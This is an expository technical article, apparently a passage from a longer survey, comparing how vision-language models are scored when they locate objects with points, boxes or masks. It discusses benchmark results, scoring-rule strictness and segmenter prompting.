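As a target shrinks, a random point's chance of hitting it falls in proportion to the target's area, while a random box's chance of passing falls with the square of that area. For the smaller target, a random point is more than 1,000 times as likely to count as correct as a random box.

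These figures show how strict the rules are, but they aren't a baseline to subtract from a model's score, because a model that can't use the description will usually pick something prominent. That is how Qwen2.5-VL-72B could box 35% of RefCOCO targets when the phrase was only "the one".

Once a model has found the object, it must also place a box more precisely than a point. A point counts as correct anywhere on a square target, but a box of exactly the right size reaches an IoU of 0.5 only if its centre falls within a central region about a quarter of the target's area.

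### Converting one format into another

A program can turn a mask into a box by taking the outermost pixels on each side, and a box into a point by taking its centre. Turning a point into a box, or a box into a mask, requires a guess or a segmentation model.

Even when one format can be converted to another, the conversion can introduce errors. Suppose a model outlines the ellipse from the first section perfectly but adds one stray pixel 100 pixels to the right of it. The mask's IoU stays above 0.99, but the box around the mask is now 300 pixels wide instead of 200, and its IoU with the labelled box is 0.67.

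The centre of a box can also miss the object, as with the chairs and dining tables in *PinGround* or a ring such as a bicycle tyre. Choosing the pixel inside the mask that is farthest from its edge avoids this, but it requires a mask, because a box doesn't show which parts of it the object fills.

If the label is a box, the centre of the predicted box is a safe choice of point, because it lies inside the label whenever the two boxes have an IoU above 0.5. If the centre were outside the label, at least half of the predicted box would be outside too. That part would be at least as large as the overlap, so the overlap could be at most half of the union. On a dataset with box labels, a model's box centres would therefore get at least as many point hits as its boxes get passes at IoU 0.5.

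A hit is much weaker evidence of a good box, because a box around the whole photograph has its centre on whatever is in the middle, however small.

### Points and boxes from the same models

Wang and colleagues report results for both points and boxes from four models on the same datasets. The table gives F1 for points, then F1 for boxes at IoU 0.5.

| Dataset | LocateAnything-3B | Rex-Omni-3B | SEED1.5-VL | Ovis2.5-2B |
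|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 83.9 / 70.1 | 80.5 / 72.0 | 78.2 / 71.3 | 73.4 / 56.2 |
| LVIS | 76.6 / 62.3 | 70.8 / 64.3 | 70.7 / 65.6 | 52.8 / 54.4 |
| Dense200 (crowded) | 87.6 / 74.0 | 82.5 / 78.4 | 72.1 / 76.9 | 36.4 / 17.9 |
| VisDrone (tiny objects) | 60.4 / 63.0 | 58.9 / 61.6 | 56.7 / 55.9 | 23.8 / 21.0 |
| HumanRef | 84.7 / 82.9 | 83.8 / 85.4 | 83.1 / 88.2 | 72.5 / 70.6 |
| RefCOCOg test | 91.0 / 88.8 | 85.1 / 86.8 | 84.2 / 85.2 | 83.1 / 87.6 |

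On COCO, all four models score 7 to 17 higher with points than with boxes. On RefCOCOg, which also uses COCO photographs, three of the four score higher with boxes. Each RefCOCOg query has one fairly large target, so a model that picks the right object will usually be marked correct with either format. A COCO photograph can contain many objects, some of them small or partly hidden, and a model may find one of these but draw a box that doesn't overlap it by half.

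At an IoU threshold of 0.95, LocateAnything-3B's box score on COCO is 65 lower than its point score. That difference measures how well the boxes fit and is almost no evidence of whether the model finds more objects when it points.

### How much of the lead comes from the rule

If points scored higher than boxes only because their scoring rule is more lenient, their lead should be largest on tiny objects. A box around a car 20 pixels wide fails at IoU 0.5 if it is shifted 7 pixels sideways, while a point aimed at the car's centre can be almost 10 pixels off and still count as correct. For a target 300 pixels wide, the limits are 100 and 150 pixels, and a model that has found the object rarely errs by that much in either format.

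VisDrone has the smallest objects, yet points have no consistent lead there. Ovis2.5-2B scores 2.8 higher with points and SEED1.5-VL 0.8 higher, but Rex-Omni-3B and LocateAnything-3B score about 2.6 higher with boxes. If the evaluation scored VisDrone's points against its labelled boxes, the centres of LocateAnything-3B's own boxes would have scored at least 63.0, which is higher than the points it gave when asked for them directly.

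Training may explain this, since only 2.2% of the queries in LocateAnything's training data ask for points, while 66.9% are for object detection. The detection images average 31 labelled targets and the pointing images average 15. But a lack of training on crowded scenes can't be the whole explanation, because the same model scores 13.6 higher with points on Dense200.

Further training can also shrink the gap. On Dense200, a version of Rex-Omni trained only with supervision scores 72.9 with points and 60.2 with boxes. The final version scores 82.5 with points and 78.4 with boxes, which reduces the gap from 12.7 to 4.1.

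When Wang and colleagues ran LocateAnything's one-pass decoding on Dense200 without its slower fallback, the model's mean box F1 over several IoU thresholds fell from 61.3 to 46.8, but its point F1 rose slightly, from 87.6 to 89.4. The known weakness of one-pass decoding is that it can place a coordinate between two neighbouring objects. This can spoil a box, whereas a point has no edges and only two coordinates to get right. Much of the lead of points over boxes in crowded scenes therefore probably comes from boundary errors that point scoring doesn't penalise.

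The smaller differences in the table are uncertain. For LocateAnything-3B in its default mode, the paper gives two mean box scores on Dense200, 58.7 and 61.3, and two on the RefCOCOg test set, 77.6 and 74.8. A gap of 2 or 3 on those datasets could disappear in another run. The two box scores for VisDrone agree to within 0.1. The large lead on COCO also depends on who ran the test, since *GroundingPI* measured only 73.8 for LocateAnything's points, about 4 above Wang and colleagues' box score.

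GPT-6 Astra's scores suggest an even smaller gap. On COCO, it scored 82.2 with points in *GroundingPI* and 79.8 with boxes at IoU 0.5 in *GroundAnything*. On VisDrone, the scores were 65.6 and 65.2. These comparisons are rough because the two evaluations may have used different prompts and image samples.

Points are therefore the most reliable format only in the sense that models meet the requirement for a point more often, because it is less strict. This advantage is largest in ordinary scenes with many objects and mostly disappears on tiny targets. These results don't show that asking for a point helps a model choose the right object.

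### Robot tasks with parallel point and box questions

The robot-skills benchmark by Qi and colleagues has pointing and box tasks for the same three kinds of target: general objects, objects identified by their position, and parts of objects. The table covers general objects. The last two columns divide each model's score by the human score in that format to make the results more comparable.

| Model | Point hits | Mean box IoU | Points, relative to people | Boxes, relative to people |
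|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.5% | 0.830 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 0.411 | 73% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 0.144 | 58% | 17% |
| InternVL3-8B | 52.7% | 0.369 | 55% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.1% | 0.221 | 41% | 27% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 23.5% | 0.109 | 25% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 14.1% | 0.276 | 15% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.2% | 0.007 | 6% | 1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B | 2.9% | 0.320 | 3% | 39% |

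GPT-5's 70.0% can't be compared directly with its mean IoU of 0.411, because that mean is compatible with an accuracy at IoU 0.5 of anything from 0% to 82%. Every box could have an IoU of 0.411, in which case none would reach the 0.5 threshold, or 82% of the boxes could have an IoU of exactly 0.5 while the rest missed completely.

The order of the models is more informative. Molmo-7B-D hits more targets with points than DeepSeek-VL-7B, but DeepSeek-VL-7B's mean box IoU is more than twice as high. LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B almost never hits a target with a point, yet its mean box IoU is higher than Claude's. Large boxes in the middle of the image could account for some of that overlap, but a model with this mean IoU should hit more than 3% of the targets. LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B probably has trouble giving points in the requested form.

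Some rows are poor evidence about either format. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's box score is near zero, but its F1 on the RefCOCO family in *FindIt* is 83.3, so its coordinates were probably read at the wrong scale. Gemini 2.5 Pro's box coordinates may also have been read in the wrong order. The pointing task excludes very small and very large masks, so its scores don't show how points perform on tiny targets.

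### Models trained for one format

Molmo learned to locate things mainly by pointing, while Qwen and GLM models usually answer with boxes. *Point-It-Out* (Xue, Ge and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of about 600 questions for robots and driving, lets each model answer in the format that suits it. Molmo-7B-D and RoboPoint, a model fine-tuned on robot data, give points, while GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models give boxes. For the 501 questions about locating objects or choosing where to act, people drew masks as labels.

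An earlier method, from the developers of RoboPoint, measured the share of points that fall inside the mask. For a model that gave a box, it sampled points evenly from the whole box. This put boxes at a disadvantage, since even a perfect box around the ellipse from the first section gets only 79%, while a single point on the ellipse gets 100%. *Point-It-Out* therefore divides a box's IoU with the mask by the IoU of the tightest possible box:

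$$s = \frac{\text{IoU}(\text{predicted box},\ \text{mask})}{\text{IoU}(\text{tightest box},\ \text{mask})}$$

A perfect box now scores 1 whatever the object's shape, but the correction has side effects. The shifted box from the first section, which has an IoU of 0.68 with the labelled box, scores 0.83 here because much of the area it misses is an empty corner outside the ellipse. A box 10% narrower and 10% shorter than the tightest one scores 1.07, more than a perfect box. The formula also applies only to boxes, and the paper's description of the score includes no equivalent for points. Points are presumably still scored by the share that fall inside the mask, so it is unclear how fair the comparison between formats is.

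Molmo-7B-D, which answers with points, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which answers with boxes, are among the best models on these questions, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro and RoboRefer, a model fine-tuned for grounding. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also give boxes but do clearly worse. NVIDIA suggests on the benchmark's project page that Molmo and Qwen do well because they were trained on a large amount of grounding data. That explanation fits the results better than an advantage for either format. Parts of objects are difficult for both Molmo and Qwen, which score below 0.5 on them.

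Each model answers in only one format, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much less accurate a model is outside its usual format. Its designers chose the formats based on earlier findings that Molmo and RoboPoint struggle with boxes and that GPT-4o gives boxes more easily than points. Molmo's mean box IoU of 0.109 in the benchmark by Qi and colleagues supports the finding about Molmo and RoboPoint.

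But Molmo can score poorly even in its preferred format, points. Its hit rate in that benchmark was 23.5%, while the paper by Wang and colleagues reports an F1 of 83.6 for its points on the RefCOCOg test set. The images differ, but a gap this large suggests that the benchmark's prompt or parser didn't suit the model.

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, boxes seem at least as reliable as points on RefCOCOg. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 79.4 for its points on the test set, and *FindIt* reports 82.5 for its boxes at IoU 0.5. The two evaluations differ in other ways, so the small gap between these scores proves little. But the scoring rule for points is more lenient, so points should have scored well ahead of boxes if they were much easier for the model.

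GETok comes closest to a test of all three formats. On the RefCOCOg test set, Ren and colleagues report an F1 of 82.9 for its points and 87.6 accuracy at IoU 0.5 for boxes written with grid tokens, though the two scores may come from different training runs. The main GETok paper reports 70.9 for its masks, but that score measures average overlap, so the lower number doesn't mean that masks miss the target more often. A system that found the target 87.6% of the time and outlined it with an average IoU of 0.81 would score about 71.

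### Which prompt gives a segmenter the best mask

Feeding different prompts to one segmenter puts every answer in the same format, so the scores are directly comparable. The scores also depend on how the segmenter handles each kind of prompt.

Ren and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the query "a zebra behind another zebra facing the camera". A point on the rear zebra is as ambiguous as the point on a sleeve, and a box around the rear zebra also contains part of the front one. GETok passes a box and several points to SAM to reduce both kinds of ambiguity.

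According to *BREPS* (2026), a study of how segmenters respond to imperfect boxes, earlier research found that a box gives the best mask on the first attempt, often as good as or better than the mask from several corrective points. This favours prompting with boxes, provided the box is on the right object.

*RemoteReasoner* (2025), a system for aerial images, shows how much the segmenter can change the result. When the segmenter, SAM, was given only the VLM's box, its masks had a gIoU of 42.4. When a program added the centre of the box as a point, the gIoU rose to 71.0. The point added no new information from the VLM, so the gain of almost 29 points came entirely from how SAM used the prompt. Without the point to mark what to include, SAM may have outlined a smaller region or the background inside the box. The box-only score would therefore have been a very misleading measure of how well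 the VLM located its targets in this set-up.

Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Semantics and Geometry*, also found that combining a box with points worked well on aerial images. Their VLM gives SAM 2 one box and two points on the target. They trained it with a reward based on the final mask's IoU, not the box's accuracy, so it could learn whatever prompts worked well with SAM 2. It reached a gIoU of 73.4 on EarthReason, a reasoning-segmentation test of aerial images, 2.4 higher than the best earlier system. Adding points to mark what SAM 2 should leave out made the results unstable on these varied backgrounds.

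*NOVO* (2025) compares points with rough masks as prompts on the ReasonSeg validation set, using the same VLM and training settings:

| Prompt | gIoU | cIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 55.8 | 52.3 |
| Rough mask | 59.9 | 66.1 |
| Both | 66.3 | 69.0 |

With 200 items, the 4-point difference in gIoU between points and rough masks could be due to chance. The larger, 14-point difference in cIoU suggests that points do worst on big objects, where they may lead the segmenter to outline only a part, but cIoU varies a lot on this set. The higher gIoU with both prompts is better evidence that points and rough masks complement each other.

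*CoT Referring* (2025) reports that SAM is sensitive to the number of points, so a test with one point per object can't represent pointing in general. The paper's 25 yes-or-no points form a five-by-five grid inside the box, so they amount to a very coarse mask.

Segmenters also handle some formats better than others. MedSAM, a version of SAM for medical images, was trained only with boxes, and *Seeing Through the Tool* (2026) found that it fails when given a single point but still works with a box. With single points, SAM 3 had a Dice score of 0.82 on clear medical images and 0.70 when surgical tools covered part of the target. Dice is twice the area shared by the predicted and correct masks, divided by the sum of their areas. A correct point can therefore still produce a poor mask because of the segmenter's training or because the target is partly hidden.

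### Comparisons that are missing

None of these studies scores the centres of a model's existing boxes as points and compares the result with points the same model gave directly. This is the most useful missing test and one of the easiest to run. If the centres scored as well as the direct points, the usual lead for points would come from the scoring rule alone. If they scored lower, asking for a point would help the model find the target, at least where the label is a box. With mask labels, the comparison would need to allow for rings and bent objects, whose box centres can fall outside the mask.

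Masks lack an equally simple figure because most papers report only their average overlap. Readers could tell a failure to find the object from a loose outline if papers also reported the share of predicted masks that reach an overlap of 0.5 with the labelled masks, and the share of boxes drawn around those predicted masks that reach 0.5 with the labelled boxes.

None of these studies compares one VLM's points alone, boxes alone and both together as segmenter prompts on everyday photographs. *RemoteReasoner* has no condition with points alone, and *NOVO* doesn't test boxes. GLM models do well on box benchmarks, but none of the studies reports paired point and box scores for them. It is also unknown whether a model is more likely to report that a target is absent when the prompt asks for a point than when it asks for a box. Any new test should report its results by target size, because a single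 average would hide the difference between COCO, where points score much higher, and VisDrone, where they often don't.
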